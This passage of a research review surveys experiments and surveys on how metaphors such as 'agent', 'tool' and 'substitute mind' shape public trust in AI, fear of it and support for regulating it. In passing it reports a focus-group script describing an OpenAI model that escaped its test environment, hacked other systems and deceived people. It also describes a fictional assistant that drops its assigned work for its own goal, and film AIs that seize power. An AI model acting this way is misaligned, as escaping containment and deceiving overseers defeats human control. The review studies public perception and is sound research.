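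Hou and colleagues acknowledge that small effects could matter if people encountered the same language every day for years, which a single session cannot test. About 89% of their participants had already used a chatbot, so personal experience, as well as the few pages of edited text, could influence their answers.

### Does human-like language increase trust?

Too much trust in AI leads to overreliance. In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whether human-like wording increases trust. Their team included Bender, one of the best-known critics of such wording. They invented eight pairs of products, including two drones, two legal advisers and two personal assistants. For each pair, 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the United Kingdom, saw one product described in human-like language and the other in plain language, in random order. They then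 said which product they would trust more for themselves, which would give its users better output, or both.

People chose the product with the human-like description in 51.0% of 4,985 decisions about personal trust and 50.9% of 4,968 decisions about output. These estimates are precise because there were so many decisions. Assuming the decisions were independent, human-like wording added at most two or three choices in a hundred.

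Results for some products differed from the average. In decisions about personal trust, people preferred the human-like descriptions of personal assistants and of systems that recommend things to buy or do. In the first round of the study, they preferred the plain descriptions of drones. With so many comparisons, some differences like these would arise by chance, and only the preference for human-like personal assistants reappeared clearly in the second round. Still, it would make sense for people to want an assistant, but not a drone, to sound friendly.

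Some of the written comments show that plain language can keep people from realising that a product is AI. One participant chose a product whose description replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching", and said they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Replacing mind words with technical ones may therefore lead people to forget what they know about AI's failures, which could increase overreliance instead of reducing it.

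An experiment in Germany also found that machine-like wording can increase trust. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, had 862 people read a news article about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. The article emphasised either progress or risk, and in each case presented the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither. The table shows the differences in trust, on a seven-point scale, compared with the version that emphasised risk and used neither kind of wording.

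| Description of the chatbot | Article about risk | Article about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | +0.43 |
| Human-like | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Machine-like | +0.48 | +0.43 |

Machine-like wording raised trust by about half a point when the article emphasised risk, but not when it emphasised progress. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that readers of the risk article needed reassurance, which either kind of wording could provide. Alternatively, the result may depend on one unusual group, the roughly 140 people who read about risk with neither kind of wording. The other five groups are within about 0.2 points of each other.

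Describing a chatbot as precise and objective avoids human-like language, but it also implies that the chatbot's answers will be accurate, which gives people who believe the description a reason to trust them. Calling the chatbot a tool can imply the same thing, since people expect a tool such as a calculator to be right. Machine-like descriptions may therefore be no safer than human-like ones for critics who want to prevent overreliance.

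The quality of the answers is also a concern. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer to every question in more than one block. This would have removed about three-quarters of their participants, so before analysing the data they changed the rule to exclude only those who did so in five or more blocks. Many participants may have been clicking through without much thought, or the original rule may have been too strict.

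In a second experiment, 868 people talked to a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. Some talked to "Kai", which had a human face and a warm style, and others to "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and a terse style. People felt a stronger personal connection with Kai, by 0.54 points, but did not trust it more or find it more useful overall. Because the name, picture and style all changed together, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of wording. It suggests that people can feel closer to a chatbot without trusting it more.

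In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe et al., 2020), 260 people used a conversational system that a human secretly operated. The researchers kept the system's behaviour the same but introduced it with different metaphors, such as a toddler, a wry teenager or an experienced butler, chosen to suggest different levels of warmth and competence. After using the system, people rated it more highly if the metaphor had suggested low competence rather than high competence, presumably because the system exceeded their expectations.

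This is one of the few experiments to use everyday metaphors for AI, including a kind of servant, the butler. It measured whether people found the system usable and wanted to keep using it and cooperating with it, but it also suggests one way metaphors could affect expectations of failure. Someone who expects a butler may notice mistakes that someone who expects a toddler would forgive. Current chatbots are far more capable than those of 2020, so calling one a toddler might no longer be the better way to introduce it.

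### "Algorithm", "AI" and "Super Intelligence"

Even a change of name can affect how people see a system. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) gave each of 397 people one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "robot", "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence", and asked what they associated with it. Participants were given no description of any particular system.

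People saw artificial intelligence as more human-like than most of the alternatives, and as less controllable by humans than computers, computer programs and robots. The choice of term explained 14% of the variation in how controllable people thought the technology was. This is a much larger effect than any that Hou and colleagues found for loss of control, but the two results are not directly comparable because Hou and colleagues kept the subject the same and changed how the text described it. Here, the terms referred to different things, such as a computer and a robot, so people may have been reporting what each word means.

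The term used for the system had no detectable effect on how well people thought it would perform, compared with a human, on 13 tasks, including predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. People can therefore think "artificial intelligence" is harder to control than a "computer program" without expecting it to do the job any better or worse.

In a second study, Langer and colleagues put six of the terms into stories in which a system or a human manager either assigned maintenance jobs in a factory or evaluated call-centre staff from recordings of their calls. The 622 participants rated how fair the decision was and how much they trusted whoever made it. People trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues call these overall differences, but because of how they set up their analysis, the figures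 apply only to the story about evaluating staff. A "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings in that story and the worst in the one about assigning jobs.

Each combination of term and story had only about 44 readers, enough to detect effects of about 0.6 but not much smaller ones, so the pattern for individual terms may change in a larger study. The terms also made no difference to answers on a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was just. Still, the results are a reason not to treat polls that use different names for AI as if they had asked the same question.

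On September 29, 2026, a US executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" without changing its legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'*. Langer and colleagues ran their study before the order and did not test this label. Their participants already saw artificial intelligence as harder to control than a computer program, so a grander name might increase fear of losing control. Or people might soon treat it as another word for AI and stop noticing its literal meaning. Researchers could test these possibilities by giving people the same agency notice with either name and asking what they think could go wrong.

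## Experiments that change what people are told about AI

Calling an AI system an agent only hints that it acts on its own. In other experiments, researchers tell people outright what a system can do, or what dangers AI poses, and measure how their fears and policy preferences change. A plain statement should usually have more effect than a hint, so these experiments give a rough upper limit on the effect a change of metaphor could have in one sitting.

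### An assistant called Corion

Stories about AI often combine autonomy, the ability to govern oneself, with sentience, the ability to sense and feel. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. Autonomy is the main feature of the agent metaphor, while sentience belongs more to the substitute mind. In pilot studies with 374 Americans, people associated autonomy with independence and control, sentience with feeling and awareness, and free will with both.

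The four main experiments had 2,702 participants, all American adults recruited through Prolific. They read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. The descriptions varied as follows:

- **Autonomous:** Corion can turn itself on at any time and acts independently of others. When a breeze cools the room, it turns itself on and decides to read about wind and heat instead of doing calculations.
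- **Not autonomous:** Corion can never turn itself on. It stays off when the breeze comes, until someone wants a calculation.
- **Sentient:** Corion has senses, moods and emotions. It feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays content for a long time afterwards.
- **Not sentient:** Corion has no senses or moods, and does not feel the breeze.

Everyone then read the same story about Corion's working day. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and told it to work overtime, although its colleagues could stop.

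Participants rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind from 0 to 100. They also answered questions about AI in general on seven-point scales. Three questions measured perceived harm, such as whether AI may harm future generations. Another three measured support for bans, such as a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans". Others measured whether participants thought AI deserves respect and fair treatment.

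The autonomous Corion drops its work for a goal it chose itself, which is a mild case of misalignment. But Pauketat and colleagues did not ask people what might go wrong with Corion, so their results show how harmful people think AI is, not how people expect it to fail.

Experiment 1 varied only autonomy. People who read about the autonomous Corion gave its autonomy an average rating of 75, compared with 12 for the other version. They also thought AI in general was more harmful, by about half a point out of seven (d = 0.28), but they were not clearly more willing to ban it. Experiment 2 varied only sentience. Describing the AI as sentient raised both perceived harm and support for bans by about half a point (d = 0.32 and 0.30).

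People inferred more than the text stated. Reading that Corion was sentient raised their rating of its autonomy by 37 points, and reading that it was autonomous raised their rating of its sentience by 30. Experiment 2 therefore cannot show whether people were reacting to Corion's sentience or to the autonomy they assumed came with it.

Experiments 3 and 4 dealt with this by describing both capacities to everyone, in all four combinations. The table's effect sizes for these two experiments are converted from the published test results.

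| Experiment | People | Capacity added | Perceived harm (d) | Support for bans (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | +0.28 | No clear effect |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomy | +0.24 | No clear effect |
| 3 | 741 | Sentience | No clear effect | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomy | +0.11 | No clear effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | Sentience | No clear effect | No clear effect |

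Once the text stated whether Corion was autonomous, making it sentient no longer made AI seem more harmful. People in Experiment 2 were most likely afraid of the autonomy they had inferred, and an exploratory analysis by Pauketat and colleagues is consistent with this. If so, the substitute-mind metaphor frightens people mainly when they assume that a mind has a will of its own. Pauketat and colleagues also suggest that the release of ChatGPT could instead have changed how people reacted to sentient AI between the second and third experiments.

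Describing AI as autonomous increased perceived harm in all three experiments that varied autonomy, but the effect was smaller in larger samples. The average effect, weighted by number of participants, is about 0.16, or 6 to 7 extra people in a hundred by the rough conversion used for political metaphors. That is small for a text that changed people's view of Corion's autonomy by 63 points in Experiment 1, and the word "agent" alone would presumably have a smaller effect. But the questions about harm covered all AI, so they may have missed people who expected trouble from Corion without thinking worse of other systems.

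Pauketat and colleagues also pooled the four experiments and found much larger average effects, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.92 for sentience. These figures combine every outcome, including whether people rated Corion as autonomous after reading that it was, so they are weak evidence about fear or policy.

Accurate information can also make people less inclined to think of AI as sentient. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by public communication researchers at the FrameWorks Institute, reports tests of several definitions of AI. Beforehand, some participants defined AI as a sentient, autonomous entity, while others described it as computation, something people create, or an imitation of human intelligence. The two most effective definitions helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data and led them to focus less on AI as sentient or conscious. But if people fear AI's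 autonomy, a definition that only makes AI seem less conscious may not reassure them much.

### Why more fear need not mean more support for bans

In the Corion experiments, autonomy made AI seem more harmful without clearly increasing support for bans, although people who thought AI was harmful did tend to favour bans. The correlation between the two was between 0.45 and 0.58. Part of the explanation may be that the expected effect was too small to detect. Suppose that the whole correlation exists because fear makes people want bans. Then:

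expected change in support for bans = change in perceived harm × correlation

If fear rises by 0.16 on average and its correlation with support for bans is about 0.5, support should rise by only 0.08. Detecting that reliably would require about 2,500 people per group, but the three experiments on autonomy combined had only about 1,220 per group. The results therefore show that a small increase in fear has at most a very small effect on support for these bans, but they don't rule out an effect of fear on policy preferences.

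The policy questions also covered only bans. Someone alarmed by an assistant that turns itself on has no obvious reason to want AI-enhanced humans banned, and might prefer an off switch, a supervisor or an independent test. These experiments therefore don't show whether autonomy increases demand for oversight in general.

People may also have had competing reactions. Both autonomy and sentience made them more likely to think that AI deserves respect or fair treatment, which could make a ban less attractive. This might explain why sentience reduced support for bans in Experiment 3. But the reduction did not recur in the larger Experiment 4, so it may have been due to chance.

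Fear also gives people little reason to support a policy that seems useless. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna describes a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, one group read nothing and the others read one of three articles. All three explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One described only the dangers, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

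The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of people who read nothing. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. But all three articles increased support for regulation by a federal agency, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Average support for regulation was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they were more confident that regulation would work and found the article more credible.

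These results suggest that fear and confidence in a policy each matter to a degree that depends on the policy. A pause requires little faith in regulators' ability to inspect an AI system, while a new agency requires a lot. Fear may also weaken that faith, since the warning packet used by Hou and colleagues reduced people's confidence in safety testing.

Johanna advises caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so something other than fear or hope may have caused the differences. Because all three articles described both misuse and loss of control, the experiment cannot show which of these risks people had in mind when they supported regulation.

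### Handing government work to an agent

Much larger effects appeared when researchers described specific ways in which a government could lose control of its AI. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat government AI as a principal–agent problem. On their account, an AI system needs no motives to cause the familiar trouble with agents, because biased data or a poorly defined objective can make its results differ from what the government wanted. They identify three particular difficulties:

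- **Assessability:** officials and citizens cannot tell how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Dependency:** the government loses the human expertise it would need to stop using the system.
- **Contestability:** people have no practical way to challenge the system's decisions.

Each difficulty removes a safeguard people would want with a human agent, such as an explanation, the option of hiring someone else, or a way to complain.

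Wuttke and colleagues surveyed 1,201 people from an online panel in the United Kingdom and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three scenarios, about tax, welfare benefits and bail. In one version of the tax scenario, human officials checked returns slowly by hand and sometimes made mistakes. In another, an AI system checked each return in seconds, refunds arrived sooner and costs fell. The remaining versions described these advantages and then added one of the three difficulties. In the dependency version, for example, the tax office had laid off so many auditors that nobody could find the cause of repeated errors in self-employed people's returns.

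The version that described only benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also increased people's sense of losing control over government decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. People could apparently believe that AI would make the government work better and still feel they had less say in it.

All three difficulties reduced trust to below its level in the version with human officials, despite the benefits. The sense of losing control rose to 5.43 for dependency and assessability, and to 5.36 for contestability. These increases are about 0.9 of the spread in people's answers, more than five times the average effect of Corion's autonomy on perceived harm. After reading about one of the difficulties, between 65.6% and 70.5% of people wanted the state to use less AI.

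This comes closer to the central question about oversight than the Corion experiments do, but the texts changed much more than whether AI seemed like an agent. They described lay-offs, uncorrected mistakes and a manufacturer that refused to explain its product. The contestability version ended by calling the tax office "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No version had human officials or a private contractor causing the same problems, so people may have been objecting to a badly run tax office rather than to AI.

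The questions also limit what the results show about oversight, because people could say only that the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. Someone who wanted to keep the system but add a human appeals office could not say so. The meaning of "more AI" also depended on how much AI the scenario already included. With human officials, 45.4% wanted more AI, compared with 23% when AI already checked every return, but that drop does not necessarily mean that anyone liked AI less.

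"Loss of control" also has a slightly different meaning here than usual. Wuttke and colleagues asked whether people were losing control over important government decisions and whether "anonymous forces" made decisions that affected their lives. Someone could agree because they distrusted the government or the manufacturer. The dependency scenario comes closest to the usual meaning, since the tax office could hardly return to human auditing even if the AI made mistakes or someone manipulated it.

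### Does one danger crowd out another?

If metaphors direct attention to different failures, a person who starts to fear one failure might worry less about the others. Bender and other critics similarly argue that talk of human extinction distracts public debate from present harms such as bias and disinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

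The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent. Three groups each read five items about either existential threats from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be.

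Headlines about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted their p-values for the number of tests. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as statistically significant.

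| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Seriousness | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Seriousness | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
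| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. The exception came from the second experiment, in which people rated immediate harms as less serious after reading about existential threats. This result narrowly missed statistical significance and is the best evidence for distraction. But the third experiment, which was larger, found a slight increase. In every group, people also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

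Fear of one AI danger therefore seems more likely to spread to other dangers than to replace fear of them. Gilardi says in a University of Zurich announcement that public debate about the two kinds of risk shouldn't be "either-or". The result suggests that someone who comes to think of AI as an agent that could escape control may still worry about criminals who use it as a tool.

However, the experiments did not directly compare misuse with misalignment. Their "immediate harms" included bias, misinformation and job losses, which can have different causes. Disinformation is usually misuse, while a biased decision may come from a system nobody meant to misuse.

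Rating scales may also miss the kind of distraction found with the cancer metaphor, because someone who has just read about extinction might forget about disinformation until a survey mentions it. Researchers could check this by asking people to list their own worries before showing them the scales. The ratings also cannot show whether governments and newspapers, which have limited time and money, neglect present harms when they concentrate on future ones.

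### Pandora's box, film robots and campaign messages

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether pictures of rogue machines influence people. The experiment surveyed 1,936 American adults, chosen to represent the country, in March 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some then read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it brings many dangers and could end humanity, which the researchers call the "Pandora's box" frame. A third group read both statements, and a fourth read neither.

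The researchers also varied the pictures. Some people saw Amazon's and Apple's virtual assistants, which fit the servant metaphor. A second group saw friendly household robots, and a third saw Ultron and a Terminator, film machines that turn against humans. The rest saw no pictures. Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. Bingaman and colleagues combined these answers into a score from 0 to 4, where higher scores meant more support for AI.

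The average was 2.59 after the positive statement and 2.41 after the Pandora's box statement, a small difference (d = 0.17). Neither differed clearly from the 2.50 average among people who read no statement. The pictures, even the one of the Terminator, made no clear difference by themselves, perhaps because most people already knew what film robots were like.

Pictures and text had a joint effect. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film machines with the Pandora's box statement, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the virtual assistants with the positive one. But comparing the highest and lowest of 16 groups exaggerates the effect, because with about 120 people per group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between them. The experiment gives some evidence that a threatening picture matters more when the text explains the threat, but not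 that the effect is large.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about the dangers of AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The researchers work for advocacy, campaign and policy organisations, and say they want to mobilise the public to demand stronger rules for AI. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

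Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons, which mainly concern misuse, did better. The jobs theme does not fit neatly under misuse or misalignment, because AI can take people's jobs while working exactly as its makers and users intended. Of the five everyday metaphors, the substitute mind suggests this danger most directly.

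Trippenbach and colleagues made people rank messages against each other and had no control group, so their test cannot establish their conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. A message that ranks last can still make people more willing to act than no message at all. The researchers also did not check whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a politician.

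The wording of a single message could also affect a theme's score, since each theme had only three messages. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. People chose the other two mental health messages as most compelling about as often as they chose them as least compelling. Three different messages about existential risk might therefore have done better or worse.

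The researchers explain their ranking partly by arguing that people avoid thinking about death and find an AI takeover hard to relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this explains reactions to AI. Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, so people do not simply dismiss them.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the safeguards people demand matter more than the danger that first worries them. They say anger over chatbots' effects on teenagers could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and clearer legal liability, which would also help against larger risks. They acknowledge that the same anger might lead only to parental controls and warnings, which would do nothing about a system that escapes its developers' control.

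## Interviews and written answers on how AI could go wrong

Interviews and written answers can show what people think will go wrong with AI and why, while a rating on a five-point scale shows only how worried they are. For example, someone might write that AI is only a tool, so the danger must come from the people using it. This answer connects a metaphor to a type of failure, but it doesn't prove that the metaphor caused the belief, because people often form an opinion first and find reasons for it afterwards. It also doesn't show how common the argument is. The number of people who give a particular answer depends on the question, who agreed to take part and how the researchers sorted the replies.

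### *Terminator*, *The Matrix* and robot servants

Students in Budapest mostly described films when they imagined AI going badly wrong, according to *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026). The researchers interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student actually expected. The separate question helps distinguish imagined scenarios, such as a robot uprising, from predictions.

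Many students first pictured a bad future like the one in *Terminator*. Others mentioned *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third more or less gave a title instead of a description, assuming the interviewer would know the plot. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight mentioned it anyway.

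The students' bad futures included uprisings, rule by machines, alienation, and people with nothing useful left to do. An uprising or a machine dictatorship requires AI with ambitions of its own, as in the substitute-mind metaphor or the rebellious version of the servant metaphor. But machines without ambitions could still make humans useless by doing everything people ask. One student illustrated this with *WALL-E*, an animated film in which people sit around all day while machines look after them. In the good futures, robots were obedient servants that cooked, cleaned and ran the house, so the students used both versions of the servant metaphor.

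When someone names a film, it is hard to tell which part of the plot they have in mind. In *I, Robot*, which some students named, a central computer tries to seize power because it concludes that it must do so to follow its instruction to protect people. The autopilot in *WALL-E* keeps people from returning to Earth because of a centuries-old order. Both plots are closer to misalignment than to revolt, since the machines are still following instructions people gave them. But none of the students Vicsek and Pinter quote uses a film to make that point.

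Two students thought science fiction was highly realistic, six thought it was entirely unrealistic, and most said that films exaggerate problems that could be real. These students expected milder versions of those problems, or thought the extreme versions were 100 to 200 years away. Expecting a milder outcome does not necessarily mean expecting a different cause. For example, someone who expects a milder version of *Terminator* may still expect some hostility from AI.

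Films can also affect the views of people who don't believe them. A few students had come to like AI more because they thought films portrayed it so unfairly. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film plot, and may see little reason to act now on a danger a century away.

Sixty students in one city cannot represent the public, although the films they named were mainly Western and none of their references were specific to Hungary. *'Scary Robots'* by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), a representative survey of the British public, found that 25% of people thought AI meant robots.

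### What changed after ChatGPT

At the time of the earlier Budapest interviews, many students had never used an advanced AI system, and several had tried only assistants such as Siri, which they did not consider real AI. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they relied less on films. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by AI. Their fears had moved away from an AI revolt and towards misuse, malfunction and the effects of AI that works as intended.

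Some students thought the films might be partly right because ChatGPT could already hold a fluent conversation. Others thought that using AI had shown how much the films exaggerated. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students in each round, and news coverage of AI changed between rounds, so they cannot isolate the effect of using a chatbot. The second round ended in February 2025, before AI agents were in wide use, and students might have answered differently if an agent had, for example, deleted the wrong files.

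A real incident can also make film plots seem relevant again. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that Engagious, a message-testing firm, held with American conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support its claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. Conservatives were not convinced. In the second round, the script instead described an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Participants now found catastrophe plausible, and many were horrified.

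They also started to mention *Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. However, Engagious may have prompted these references, because the new script had compared AI risk to science fiction and Hollywood.

Participants in the first round supported six oversight policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures like these than to "more regulation" in general. If this holds more widely, people may be able to agree on some safeguards without agreeing on how AI will fail. But the groups were small and had just heard a case for safety rules.

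### Why some people rejected a warning about extinction

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,101 Americans through Prolific, asking whether they agreed with the statement and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and an answer could count under more than one.

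| Theme | Share | An argument of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Climate change will do more harm, and sooner |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments that use AI against their own people are the greater danger |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | It only takes information and rewrites it |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | AI does only what people program it to do |
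| AI has benefits | 8.8% | It can improve daily life if people use it well |
| AI is not capable of harm | 5.0% | It has no emotions, so it has no reason to take over |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Some people watch too many films |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | It could not wipe people out without one |

Some people answered that AI is only a tool, that humans are the real danger, or that people can always switch it off. These arguments follow naturally from the tool metaphor, but Rethink Priorities did not count them separately. It put the person who asked why a dangerous computer "cannot just be shut off" in the "control" category, so the share who made that argument is probably well below the category's 8.8%.

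The most confident uses of the tool metaphor appear in the answers about control. One person wrote, "It will only do as programed," a belief Wiener had attacked in 1960. Another argued that companies clearly control exactly what AI does, because most have managed to filter out illegal and sexual content. But a company can block some outputs without having chosen, or even knowing about, everything else the system has learned to do.

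People who said AI could not cause harm often reasoned from the substitute-mind metaphor, even though they rejected it. They assumed that AI would need consciousness or emotions to be dangerous, just as a dangerous person has motives, and concluded that it is safe because it has neither. Both groups therefore overlooked misalignment, which requires neither feelings nor a person's decision, as the pneumonia program showed.

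The control and incapability themes cover at most about 47 people, or 4% of everyone surveyed. Far more of those who disagreed compared AI with other threats, as the statement had invited them to do. Rethink Priorities did not sort the answers of people who agreed with the statement. Many of them may also think of AI as a tool, in which case the metaphor would not explain the disagreement.

The answers are also more than three years old. Many people said that AI was not a threat yet, and one gave as a reason that Siri could not reliably transcribe a text message. AI has since improved so much that this person might not give the same reason today.

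### What people say could go wrong

The most direct evidence of what failures people expect comes from *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026). In August 2025, the researchers asked 960 Americans to imagine using an invented chatbot called Waso. Each person read one of 24 situations, such as asking Waso for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. About half read only the situation and wrote down something that could go wrong.

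Their answers were mostly about malfunction. Poor or unsatisfactory output appeared in 27.8% of them, and hallucination, in which a system makes things up, in 26.7%. People rarely mentioned malicious use or problems that begin with the developers, such as how a company collects its data. Li and colleagues suggest that people notice the failures they meet when they use AI, and 93% of the participants used it.

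The study's design made some failures less likely to come up. Most situations cast the participant as the user, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may have discouraged people from thinking of users as the source of harm. Waso produces only text and images, so it could not edit a test file or delete someone's work. The researchers wrote the situations to illustrate 12 kinds of failure, none of which corresponds to misalignment.

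The other half of participants also read what went wrong, such as Waso suggesting a recipe with a cereal that contains nuts. Everyone then named a possible consequence, and the two halves tended to name the same ones, such as physical injury for the recipe. People seem to have worked out who might get hurt from what they were using the chatbot for, without thinking much about how it would fail. Someone who reasons this way could worry a lot about AI without having a view on whether misuse or misalignment is more likely.

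When Li and colleagues asked who should deal with the potential harms, 48.9% of participants mentioned governments and regulators, 46.7% mentioned AI companies, and only 11.6% mentioned users. So even people who expect ordinary mistakes often want someone other than the user to be responsible for preventing them.

### Misuse and loss of control in people's own words

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often Americans raise misuse and control without prompting. In its nationally representative survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, 57% rated the risks of AI to society as high. Asked for their main reason, 27% of this group said that AI erodes human abilities and relationships, 18% said that it makes information less reliable, 17% doubted people's ability to control AI, and 11% mentioned crime and other malicious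 uses (chapter *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*). Control was therefore the main worry of about 10% of all adults, and malicious use that of about 6%.

But "control" can mean different things. The man Pew Research Center quotes on control feared that society would regulate AI too slowly, which would leave society exposed to misuse as much as to misalignment. The category of misuse can be just as broad. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) groups criminal use and unauthorised surveillance with energy consumption and copyright under "irresponsible use".

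Misuse came up more often than loss of control in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. For this study, a version of the company's model Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. It asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against what they valued, and another Claude-based program sorted the answers. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%. Malicious use was at 13.0%, and existential risk, which included misaligned or uncontrollable AI, was at 6.7%. Lack of regulation was a separate category, at 14.7%. The answer from Pew's man who expected slow regulation would probably have fallen into that category, so the two studies may disagree partly because they sorted similar answers differently.

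About 11% of the people in the study had no concerns. Anthropic reports that they tended either to see AI as a neutral tool, like electricity or the internet, or to trust that society would adapt. This fits the idea that the tool metaphor makes people less worried, but Anthropic does not report how many of the worried people also called AI a tool. It also interviewed its own customers, most of whom presumably liked the product enough to keep using it.

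Some people use the tool metaphor to argue for more oversight. In April 2026, the polling company YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 Americans what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. One man answered that tools "extend human capability without taking away human judgment", and that keeping AI as a tool helps people stay in control. He used "tool" to describe what AI ought to be, and his answer implies that it could become something else. By contrast, one person in Rethink Priorities' survey assumed that AI is a tool and gave this as a reason not to fear extinction.

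Another man, a member of the public, wanted a setting that let him choose when an AI system "should suggest vs. act". Karnofsky had made the same distinction between tools and agents in 2012.

One in five of the people YouGov interviewed raised long-term existential risk. This theme covered both people using AI as a weapon and AI escaping human control, so the figure does not show which of the two worried them more. YouGov counted 1,383 mentions of the theme, or nearly six for each person who raised it. This may reflect strong feelings, but the AI interviewer also adapted its questions to earlier answers, which may have kept people on the subject. The participants do not represent the country, because all of them had agreed to discuss AI with an AI.

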